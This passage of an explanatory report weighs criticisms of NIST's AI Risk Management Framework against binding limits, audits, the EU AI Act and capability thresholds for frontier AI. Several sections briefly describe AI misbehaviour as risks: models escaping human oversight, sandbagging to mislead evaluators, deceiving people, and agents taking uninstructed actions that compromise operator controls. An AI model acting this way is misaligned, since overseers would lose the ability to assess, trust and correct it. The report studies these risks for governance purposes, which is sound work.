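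| Environmental impact (Measure 2.12) | The electricity and water that a model uses | How much environmental damage its benefits justify |
| Workforce diversity (Govern 3) | The range of backgrounds and skills in the team | Whether employers ought to aim for a particular mix |

Anyone who wants NIST to keep to "measurable technical risk" therefore has to choose between two tests. One is whether an organisation can measure the subject, which electricity use passes more clearly than explainability does. The other is whether the subject is politically contested. That test may exclude electricity use, but it also means that a shift in public opinion can add a subject to the framework or remove one, even when the technology has not changed.

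Version 1.0 already leaves most of the right-hand column to others, so a supporter of a narrow framework could accept Measure 2.11 as it stands. Govern 3 is easier to criticise, because in it NIST goes beyond asking for a measurement and recommends a way of running an organisation. NIST had a practical reason for including it, since people with different experience may notice different risks, but it chose terms that also belong to a political programme.

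### Objections to the instruction

A critic can accept that NIST should keep to technical matters and still object to the Action Plan. The same part of the plan gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within NIST, the new task of evaluating Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated inaccurate and misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did.

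This work may well be useful to a government that worries about foreign propaganda, but it requires NIST's staff to decide which political claims are misleading. A strictly technical mandate would spare them such decisions. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove misinformation from its general guidance and to look for something very similar in a rival country's products. It is hard to defend both instructions on the ground that NIST should avoid contested questions.

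Another objection is that organisations will overlook harms the framework no longer mentions. Under the Map function, a team tries to work out whom its system could hurt, and a list of possible harms helps it think of ones it would otherwise miss. Deleting a reference from the framework doesn't reduce the damage done by a hiring tool that marks down women. The deletion matters less where other rules apply, as they do for a bank, which has to obey the laws against discrimination in lending whatever the AI RMF contains. The developer of a product such as an AI companion may have little else to consult, so the deletion matters more there.

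The size of this effect depends on how closely organisations follow the framework. If they mostly ignore it, the deletions will do little harm and bring the administration little benefit.

### The draft of version 2.0

NIST (2026) announced a draft of its SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 on 9 December 2026 and asked the public for comments. It describes the draft as the successor to the AI RMF 1.0. The new title follows the administration's official name for AI.

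NIST appears to have kept the four functions. It illustrated its announcement with a circular design that names Govern, Map, Measure and Manage as elements of the framework. An organisation that has arranged its procedures around those functions may therefore be able to keep that arrangement.

Readers cannot tell from the names of the functions how NIST has handled the Action Plan's instruction, because the disputed material in version 1.0 is at a more detailed level. NIST could keep all four functions but remove Govern 3, with or without changing the fairness evaluation in Measure 2.11. It could also keep every subcategory and shorten the list of harms, so that organisations followed the same steps but checked for fewer harms. Changing the seven characteristics would have a larger effect, since they determine what an organisation evaluates under Measure.

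The text may also change again, since NIST is still taking comments. How NIST responds to them will show how open the revision is. NIST consulted outsiders on what to include before drafting version 1.0, but this time the White House had decided on some of the deletions in advance.

### Who should write the list

The Action Plan has shown that the framework's list of harms depends on who controls the document. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce, whose head the president can fire, so a president can order a change to the list without proving that a risk has shrunk.

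Colorado's 2024 act referred to the latest version of the AI RMF, so if the act had survived, NIST could have changed what Colorado companies had to do by editing the framework, without a vote by Colorado's legislature. A legislature can avoid this by naming a fixed version, but then its law will refer to guidance that goes out of date.

Supporters of the revision reasonably reply that elected governments should set such lists. Neither NIST's staff nor the roughly 240 organisations that contributed to version 1.0 were elected, and many of those organisations could take part only because they had the staff and time. Voters who dislike the president's list can choose a different president. On this view, the 2023 list was political too, and the only change is that someone accountable to voters is now responsible for the list.

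But Congress is also elected, and in a 2020 statute it told NIST to establish common definitions for terms including fairness, bias and ethics. NIST would therefore find it hard to drop fairness altogether without a new act of Congress. The statute does not mention misinformation, workforce diversity or climate change, so the president has more freedom there. Congress also told NIST to update the framework periodically, so revisions are normal.

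The appeal to elected government supports a narrow framework only if elected governments deal with the questions that NIST leaves out. Colorado's new law addresses one of them by giving people who are refused a loan the right to an explanation of the software's part in the decision. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If the courts stop states from settling a question that NIST leaves out, and Congress does not act, the companies that build and use AI will settle it themselves.

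## The case for binding limits and outside checks

Other critics mostly accept the questions in the AI RMF but object that each organisation judges its own answers, from choosing the measurements to deciding whether to launch. They want a public authority to set the limits and someone independent of the organisation to check that it respects them.

Either demand can be met without the other. A bank could hire an outside auditor who confirms the 15-point gap between neighbourhoods, while nobody outside the bank has ruled on whether that gap is too large. A legislature could also cap the gap at five points but accept the bank's own figure without checking it.

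### Who checks the answers

In September 2026 a broad coalition of campaign groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about the most advanced AI systems (ARI, 2026). The coalition called for binding safety standards set by the government, not AI companies, and for mandatory, independent audits. It welcomed the companies' voluntary promises of openness but wrote that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". As reasons for acting now, it cited whistleblowers' accounts and recent incidents in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

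British legislators reached a similar conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by members of the House of Commons from three parties, lists ten gaps in the control of AI. These include the need to define harms and acceptable risks, independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop dangerous activity, and liability. The AI RMF leaves these four matters to others. For example, the assessors in Measure 1.3 can be a company's own staff, so nobody outside the company need see the results.

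*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) uses the AI RMF as its example of a process-based standard, which tells an organisation what procedures to follow without guaranteeing a result. An outcome-based standard sets a target the system must meet and lets the organisation choose the method. Most advocates of binding limits want more outcome-based standards, at least for dangerous systems.

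### Affirmative safety

In some industries, the maker of a dangerous product has to prove that it is safe enough before using or selling it. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose the same rule for AI systems capable enough to endanger whole societies. A regulator would list the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Before developing or deploying a system, the developer would have to present evidence that its activities kept each risk below the limit.

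Affirmative safety reverses the usual burden of proof. A regulator normally needs evidence that a product is dangerous in order to stop it, but under this approach a lack of evidence counts against the developer. Wasil and colleagues support this with the physicist Richard Feynman's comments on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Earlier flights had returned safely despite unexpected erosion, and Feynman argued that this did not guarantee the safety of later flights, because nobody fully understood the erosion. A developer whose model behaves strangely in tests but has not yet hurt anyone is in a similar position.

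Wasil and colleagues base their numerical limits for AI on those used in fields such as nuclear power. US reactor designers, for example, must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. For AI, the paper suggests, only as illustrations, limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread rise in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

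The figures are also incomplete without a unit, since a limit of 1 in 100,000 could apply to each model, each company or each year. If ten companies each released ten models a year, and every model just met that limit per model, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, assuming the risks were independent. Over a century, the chance would be nearly one in ten. A regulator would have to decide how much risk the whole industry may create and then divide it up.

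Wasil and colleagues compare their proposal with the AI RMF themselves. The table follows their comparison, with some detail from NIST's text.

| Point | AI RMF | Affirmative safety |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary, so companies may ignore it | A legal requirement |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation takes its limits from law and sector guidelines, or sets its own | A regulator sets a limit for each category of risk |
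| Proof | The organisation satisfies itself | The developer satisfies the regulator |
| Decision to stop | The organisation decides when risk is unacceptable | A regulator reviews the evidence and decides |
| Scope | AI systems of every kind | Highly capable systems that pose risks to society |

The two approaches are closer on proof than the table may suggest, since NIST's Measure 2.6 already calls for a demonstration of safety. Affirmative safety would keep that demonstration but judge it against the level of risk the public accepts, rather than the level the organisation accepts. Wasil and colleagues also credit the framework with giving people a common language. They strongly agree with NIST that development should stop where catastrophic risks are present, but object that no regulator applies this principle.

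### A safeguard that only society would buy

Even an honest company that calculates correctly can choose a poor limit, because it may not bear the harm. For example, a system might have a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 million of damage to people outside the company, which is an expected harm of $2 million. If a $1 million safeguard would remove the risk entirely, buying it would leave society $1 million better off on average.

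Now assume that the company would pay for only 20 per cent of the damage, because some victims might never learn what caused their loss and others might be unable to prove it or afford a lawyer. The company's own expected loss is then 1 per cent of $40 million, or $0.4 million. Spending $1 million to avoid a $0.4 million loss makes no commercial sense, so the company skips the safeguard.

A company could decline to buy a safeguard and still follow the AI RMF, since accepting a documented risk is one of NIST's four options. A conscientious company might buy it anyway, since NIST asks organisations to consider harm to other people. The framework helps such a company see the problem, but it does not make the safeguard worth more to a less conscientious one.

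The safeguard pays for itself once the company bears more than half of the damage, and lawsuits do not have to account for that whole share. If an accident would also cost the company more than $60 million in lost customers, its total exposure would exceed $100 million and it would buy the safeguard without any new law. Reputation is a weaker incentive for companies whose customers never meet the victims.

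| Arrangement | Company's expected cost without the safeguard | Does it buy the $1 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| It pays 20% of the damage | $0.4 million | No |
| It pays all of the damage | $2 million | Yes |
| It is liable for everything but has only $40 million | $0.4 million | No |
| It must insure against the full $200 million | At least $2 million in premiums | Yes, if the insurer cuts the premium for companies that have the safeguard |
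| The law forbids the risk, with a 5% chance of detection and a $20 million fine | $1.4 million, made up of $0.4 million in damages and $1 million in fines | Yes |

Full liability works in the second row because it makes the company treat everyone's losses as its own. It fails in the third because a bankrupt company cannot pay, which is a serious weakness when one accident could cost more than the developer is worth. Compulsory insurance can fix this if insurers are willing to cover the risk and able to assess it.

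A legal limit does not depend on the company's wealth, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt, but it does depend on detection. If the chance of being caught in the last row fell from 5 to 2 per cent, the expected cost of skipping the safeguard would fall to $0.8 million and the company would skip it again. Without outside checks by inspectors or auditors, the same binding limit therefore needs a much larger fine.

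A limit can also be wrong. If the safeguard cost $3 million, a rule requiring it would make the company spend $3 million to prevent $2 million of expected harm. A fully liable company would not buy the safeguard and would compensate the victims if the accident happened. Liability therefore has an advantage when the company understands the risk better than the regulator and can afford to pay for the damage. But when the harm is death or a ruined career, money may not fully compensate the victims, and the public may reasonably want a limit even if it costs more.

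### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union has gone furthest in giving risk management legal force. Its AI Act bans some practices, imposes detailed duties on systems it classes as high-risk, requires some transparency from others, and leaves most of the rest alone. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that the Act and the AI RMF define risk differently. An organisation using the AI RMF measures risk in context, while the Act categorises a system mainly by whether its intended purpose appears on a list.

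The AI RMF has no equivalent to the Act's prohibitions. The Act forbids certain kinds of social scoring, however carefully a company manages them. It also forbids AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation in ways likely to cause significant harm. That could restrain some makers of AI companions, though the Act does not list loneliness and a court might have to decide whether it counts.

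The EU AI Act lists credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. A bank that built its own loan model for use in the EU would need a risk-management system, controls on its data, automatic record-keeping, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. Much of this resembles the NIST framework's Map, Measure and Manage functions, but the bank could not apply only the parts that suited its resources.

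Article 27 of the Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and some private users of high-risk AI, including those that score people's credit. Before first using the model, the bank would have to describe which groups the model could affect, how it might harm them, how staff would supervise it, and what the bank would do if things went wrong. The bank would then have to notify a public authority of the results. Under the AI RMF, it can keep the equivalent analysis private.

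The penalties are large enough that skipping a safeguard can cost a company more than it saves. For a prohibited practice, authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

Yet even the EU has not specified how large a gap in the bank's approval rates is too large. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider, here the bank, to reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable", but gives no figure. For most uses on the high-risk list, including credit scoring, the provider also carries out its own assessment of whether the system conforms to the Act. However, a public authority can later disagree with the provider and order changes or take the system off the market.

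The main duties have not yet started. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed them.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated sexual imagery of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material |
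| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses on the list, such as credit scoring and hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products already subject to EU safety law |

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to cover credit scoring and hiring from 2 August 2026, but this has been delayed by 16 months. Supporters of binding rules can argue that companies at least know what rules to expect. Opponents can reply that a company that adopted the AI RMF in 2023 will have had almost five years of practice before those rules apply.

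### The White House Accord

The US administration has chosen to govern AI by persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

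The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. By then it is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls, including controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

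The Accord goes beyond the AI RMF by calling for an outside assessor, whereas NIST lets a company use its own staff. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December and receive the first findings a year later.

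The dated commitments do not include a limit on risk either. The standards due in January are internal, so an auditor may end up checking whether a company has followed its own rules. Such an audit is useful if the rules are strict and the company has been quietly breaking them, but it does little about a company that openly decides a $1 million safeguard is not worth buying.

### Proposals for examiners and lawsuits

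In September 2026, US senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This "duty of care" would shift some of the burden of proof to developers, as affirmative safety does. But the duty does not set a limit on risk, because a developer could take every reasonable step and still leave a risk that the public would reject.

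On 7 October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a six-principle plan for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents the principles as a guide for both legislation and executive action. The plan includes mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers, according to Stiffler's *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (2026). On the same day a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a bill would be an attempt to raise the 20 per cent in the worked example.

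A more detailed plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It lists no author or sponsor, so its support in Congress is hard to judge. Its proposals cover standards, oversight and accountability.

The standards would take the form of a hazard scale, setting limits that NIST left out of the AI RMF. NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish it within six months.

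Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while a company was still building a model, much as Pentagon staff oversee production in weapons factories. Bank supervision is another precedent, although the bank examiners' new AI guidance sets no limits of its own. The AI examiners would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

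The liability proposal covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, so it would not apply to a civilian company that skipped the $1 million safeguard. It would penalise companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. The plan as a whole treats frontier AI as a security problem, so no part of it would help someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system.

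### Cost and premature limits

Binding rules cost money, and several sets of them cost more. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state laws. Londono calls a patchwork of rules costly, confusing and self-defeating. By the time ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, three states had already passed laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI. The coalition that wrote to the Senate instead wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. They disagree about who should write the rules, and a single strict federal limit would answer the complaint about patchworks.

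Binding limits also cost money to meet. Advocates reply that a missing safeguard harms people who had no say in the decision. That is persuasive when the safeguard costs $1 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm, but it does not justify every rule. Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. A $200,000 audit takes 0.02 per cent of revenue at a company with sales of $1 billion, and 10 per cent at one with sales of $2 million. Wasil and colleagues avoid much of this problem by confining their proposal to the most capable systems, whose developers tend to be rich. The EU's rules for its listed high-risk uses, however, apply to many smaller firms.

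A harder objection to binding limits is that nobody yet knows enough to set them. American nuclear regulators had about 25 years of commercial reactor operation to draw on when they published their safety goals in 1983. Nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI, and testing cannot easily make up for the lack of it. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 trials, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a single failure. For an AI-assisted biological attack, it cannot run any trials. The risk estimate that a developer gave the regulator would therefore rest largely on expert judgement, and a precise limit could make a guess seem more reliable than it is.

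The hazard scale gives advocates a good partial answer. It ties safeguards to what a model can do, so no one has to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Similarly, staff in a biosafety laboratory know which germ they are handling and which precautions it requires. Regulators can also revise a limit as evidence accumulates. Companies may face limits even if none are published. ARI maintains that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers already face limits that they cannot read in advance.

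The remaining disagreement is about which mistake to risk. If developers must prove that a system is safe, regulators will sometimes block a safe one because nobody could prove it, and patients or customers will lose the benefits. If regulators must prove that a system is dangerous, they will sometimes let a dangerous one through. Letting a dangerous system through is worse when the company cannot undo the harm, which is the best argument for starting with a small class of very dangerous systems. The argument is much weaker for numerical limits on an office scheduling tool.

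### Box-ticking and captured auditors

Making the AI RMF compulsory could also make it worse. Schiff warns that process-based standards can lead to rigid or superficial compliance. A bank that is legally required to test its model for bias may care less about the result than one that volunteers, and may want only a document for the auditor. The auditor could then confirm that the fairness record for Measure 2.11 exists and sign off on it without considering the 15-point gap.

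Setting a target helps, but Schiff notes that outcome-based standards can be hard to audit and easy to game. If a regulator capped the gap in approval rates at five percentage points, the bank could meet the cap by approving people in the poorer neighbourhood for very small loans. The best defence is to let examiners test the system themselves, using cases the company has not seen, and to look at several outcomes together. This requires the kind of access federal examiners would have under the November proposal, and it costs more than reading documents.

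Auditors may also become too close to the companies that pay them. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor known for being strict will find it harder to win clients. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them. Schiff finds a related problem when legislators hand decisions to technical standards bodies that are less open to the public and sometimes captured by the interests they are supposed to restrain.

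Public examiners avoid the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the company they examine, but they may still favor it because they depend on it for technical knowledge or hope to work there later. For private auditors, Schiff proposes independent accreditation, transparency and public reporting. Financial auditing offers a precedent for overseeing private auditors. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts, Congress created a separate board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies.

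The comparison with accounting is imperfect. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that the company did not write, but even an independent AI auditor may have only the bank's own risk tolerance to apply.

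## The case that the most dangerous systems need a different method

Legal limits and outside auditors could change who judges a risk without changing how anyone assesses it. Some researchers think the usual method of assessment works badly for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In that method, an organisation estimates the probability and size of each harm, ranks the harms, and deals with the worst first. For a disaster that has never happened, the estimated probability may be little better than a guess, and the ranking doesn't show this.

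### Two risks with the same score

Suppose one AI system has a 0.01 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people, and another has a 50 per cent chance each year of causing one that kills 200. Multiplying probability by harm gives 100 expected deaths a year in both cases. Few people would find the two systems equally acceptable, and with good reason.

After an accident that kills 200 people, investigators can look for the fault and engineers can correct it before the next one. Some larger disasters, such as an epidemic or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, could keep growing after everyone had recognised the mistake. A large company and its insurers could also pay for the smaller accident, which would cost $2 billion at $10 million for each death. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, so most of the loss would fall on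 the victims and the public.

The 0.01 per cent estimate also deserves less trust, because it is harder to check against experience. If the 50 per cent estimate is right, the operator should see about five accidents in ten years, and a decade with none would show that the estimate was wrong. If the 0.01 per cent estimate is right, a decade without an accident is 99.9 per cent likely. But it would still be about 90 per cent likely if the true chance were 1 per cent a year, a hundred times higher. Ten years without an accident would therefore give the operator little evidence about whether to expect 100 deaths a year or 10,000.

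Even modest doubt about the rare accident greatly raises the expected number of deaths. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the assessors are wrong by that factor of a hundred, the figure rises from 100 a year to 1,090. The same doubt about the frequent accident raises its figure only from 100 to 110, because the worst possible error is that the accident is certain to happen every year.

A fair defence of multiplication is that the assessors should have used 1,090, and NIST does not require anyone to multiply. In practice, though, an organisation that records a single probability leaves out its doubt about that number, and the 10 per cent is also a guess.

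An organization can also give unlikely disasters too much weight. A one-in-ten-million chance that a spam filter kills everyone on Earth comes to about 800 expected deaths, but nobody should work on that before fixing the system that kills 200 people every other year. If large imagined harms always take priority, the budget will go to whoever imagines the worst disaster. The critics therefore need a way to tell serious but unlikely disasters from fanciful ones, and probability alone is not enough.

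### What the critics asked for

NIST heard these concerns before it drafted the framework. Brown (2021) responded to its first request for information on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Brown asked NIST to address unlikely, high-impact harms and the combined effect of small ones. One example was a recommendation system that pushes 0.1 per cent of its users towards extremism. On a service with 500 million users, that would be 500,000 people, but a test on a few hundred users would probably miss the effect.

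Brown also objected to risk assessment that starts from a system's intended use. That approach works for the bank's loan model, which has only one use, but the public will find uses for a general-purpose model that its developer never imagined. Brown therefore wanted NIST to treat generality, the breadth of tasks a system can perform, as a separate characteristic, and to avoid any calculation that requires certainty about how a system will be used.

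GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, responded to the framework's first draft in 2022 with its *Submission to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. It called for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society, a new characteristic for misuse and abuse, and a principle of alignment with human values and intentions. It also wanted each organisation to have an internal audit function that would keep checking whether the framework was improving the organisation's risk management.

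NIST was open to the subject but wanted advice that developers could act on. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) quote a 2021 NIST concept paper that mentions "aggregate risks from low probability, high consequence effects", wording very close to Brown's. The Berkeley researchers had also sent NIST comments. They assumed that the agency lacked the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophes for version 1.0, so they drafted some for it.

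Their proposals were deliberately modest. Each had to be clear, compatible with existing standards, and either measurable or at least possible to document. They asked organisations to look for unintended uses and misuses, include catastrophic risks in their impact assessments, identify harms to human rights, and report risk factors and incidents. They took a scale for rating the size of an impact from NIST's guidance on risk assessment and added factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society. They left harder matters for later publications, including a profile for general-purpose AI.

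| Request | Who made it | What NIST provided |
|---|---|---|
| More attention to unlikely disasters | Brown, GovAI, Barrett and colleagues | A statement that work should safely stop where catastrophic risks are present, with no definition of "catastrophic" |
| Generality as a characteristic | Brown | Not among the seven |
| Misuse as a characteristic | GovAI | Not among the seven, though "secure and resilient" covers unauthorised use |
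| A principle of alignment with human values | GovAI | Not among the seven |
| Catastrophic-risk factors in impact assessments | Barrett and colleagues | Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of each impact, with no list of such factors |
| A later profile for general-purpose AI | Barrett and colleagues | The narrower Generative AI Profile, 18 months after version 1.0 |

After version 1.0 appeared, Barrett and colleagues revised their paper. They thought the framework helpfully prompted organisations to consider risks to society as a whole, but found that NIST had treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. The framework's text supports their criticism, since a developer can learn from it what to do about a catastrophic risk but not how to recognise one.

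### The Berkeley profile

The Berkeley group published its own general-purpose profile in 2023 rather than wait for NIST to write one. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) updates that profile. Foundation models are models that other companies build into many different products. The profile is mainly for developers of the largest ones, and it keeps NIST's four functions and subcategory numbering.

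NIST lets organisations choose among its outcomes, but the Berkeley profile sets nine high-priority steps as the minimum for anyone using it. One of them, under Map 1.5, is for developers to set thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks, not only document their risk tolerance. As an example, the profile cites NIST's statement about stopping development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, which turns a remark from NIST's general discussion into a task.

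The Berkeley paper makes a larger change to Map 5.1. NIST asks for the likelihood and size of each impact, which a developer may be unable to estimate for a catastrophe. The paper adds the question of whether the model could lead to a catastrophe at all, and it lists factors to look for. These include usefulness for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, an ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways, and the possibility that humans lose understanding and control of the system. The spam filter has none of these features, so its developer can set the fanciful disaster aside without arguing about its probability.

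Another factor is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use diagnostic systems that fail independently, each with a 1 per cent chance of serious failure in a year. About ten systems will fail in a typical year, and patients at those hospitals can go elsewhere. If all the hospitals instead rely on one model with the same 1 per cent chance, no hospital is affected in most years, but about once a century all 1,000 are affected at once. The expected number of failures is ten a year in both cases, so a developer that looks only at the average will miss the difference.

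Under Measure 1.1 and Measure 3.2, the profile also has developers track important risks that they can't yet measure. The 2025 version adds guidance on sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in a test so that evaluators underestimate what it can do. A developer with no reliable test for sandbagging should still track it, because a reassuring test result means less if sandbagging is possible.

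The Berkeley profile also recommends that a developer check the other high-priority steps each time it decides under Manage 1.1 whether to proceed, including before it invests heavily in a new model. The timing matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before any customer had access, whereas a loan model can do little damage until a bank uses it.

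### Capability thresholds

The developers of frontier models have mostly adopted another approach in their own safety policies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a 29-author report hosted by the University of Oxford, describes it as a system of capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has to take particular precautions. For example, a developer might commit to tightening its security and restricting access before it releases a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.

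A threshold of this kind depends on what the model can do and doesn't account for how likely anyone is to do harm with it. This makes it different from a risk score, and from the limits in aviation and nuclear power, which regulators express as the probability of a harm. The invented figures below show what the threshold omits.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Yearly chance of an attack |
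|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% |
| With the model | 20 | 3 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| With the model, and twice as many attempts | 40 | 3 in 10,000 | 1.2% |

The model has the same abilities in the last two rows, so it would get the same result in a capability test, but the risk has doubled because more people are trying. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that thresholds often neglect outside conditions, including who might attack and how, and that precautions are harder to justify when developers do not tie them to a concrete route to harm. They also find thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of people's rights. For example, testing what the bank's loan model can do would not show whether the bank treats applicants fairly.

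Thresholds still have a considerable advantage because a developer can test for an ability before anyone has been hurt. To fill in the table, the developer would have to know how many people will attempt an attack and how often they will succeed, and it knows neither. A threshold also commits the developer to a response in advance, when it has less to lose than it would just before a launch. Some researchers want to combine the approaches by working out the steps from an ability to a harm and estimating a rough probability for each. This would show which step a safeguard blocks, even if the final figure remained uncertain.

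Another difficulty is the choice of baseline. Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. This is sensible if the help a model gives is already available in any library. But Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If each new model is allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the best one already on the market, the risk after 20 releases could be nearly seven times what it was at the start, even though each increase looked small. They call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but on the principle that a new system should add no risk.

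Under their policies, Meta also assesses benefits alongside risks, and Anthropic weighs the two when it defines its deployment standards, according to the report. A model that speeds up medical research could save many lives, so ignoring benefits would be a mistake. But cost-benefit analysis works poorly when the probabilities are very uncertain and some of the harms have no price. Planners who deal with climate change and natural disasters sometimes test each option against many possible futures and prefer one with tolerable results in most of them. A developer could use this method to compare a full release with a gradual one, though it is largely untested for frontier AI.

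### Which problems a better framework could solve

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems into three types. In the first, experts lack scientific consensus; in the second, frontier AI conflicts with established risk management; and in the third, organisations have failed to apply methods that experts already agree on. The distinction is useful because each type needs a different remedy. No framework can supply missing scientific knowledge. Conflicts with established risk management may require new methods, and clearer guidance may help organisations apply the agreed ones.

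The report lists seven open problems in setting the scope and objectives of risk management, and classes four of them as failures of application. For example, organisations know they should consider foreseeable misuse, but most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They also lack good ways to turn consultation with affected people into decisions.

It classes the other three as conflicts with traditional risk management. One concerns the boundary of the system an organisation should assess. Suppose a developer sells access to a model, a software company adapts it, and a hospital connects the result to its patient records. Each can assess its own part, but a danger may arise only when the parts are combined, and there is no standard way to record who depends on whom. The other two concern objectives, which traditional methods set early. A frontier developer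 may learn what its model can do only after training it, and then have to revise objectives that its earlier assessments relied on.

### Incidents and near-misses

An organisation can also prepare for failures without knowing how likely they are. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on incidents in which AI systems are the target or the source of the danger, to find gaps in its guidance. In its slides, NIST asked participants whether the existing guidance was sufficient. It proposed to update its advice on attacks against AI systems and to write new recommendations on misuse and malfunction.

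NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on an event with more than 400 participants, lists work still to do, including resources for model developers, better evidence collection, more information sharing, and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users. The last item closely resembles the boundary problem in the Oxford-hosted report.

By then, NIST had published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, arranged in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, to have a quick way of stopping them, and to verify that containment works before resuming after an incident.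 They also recommend notifying the government.

The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. The bank's loan agent paying out money outside its limits could qualify, if no attacker had caused it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

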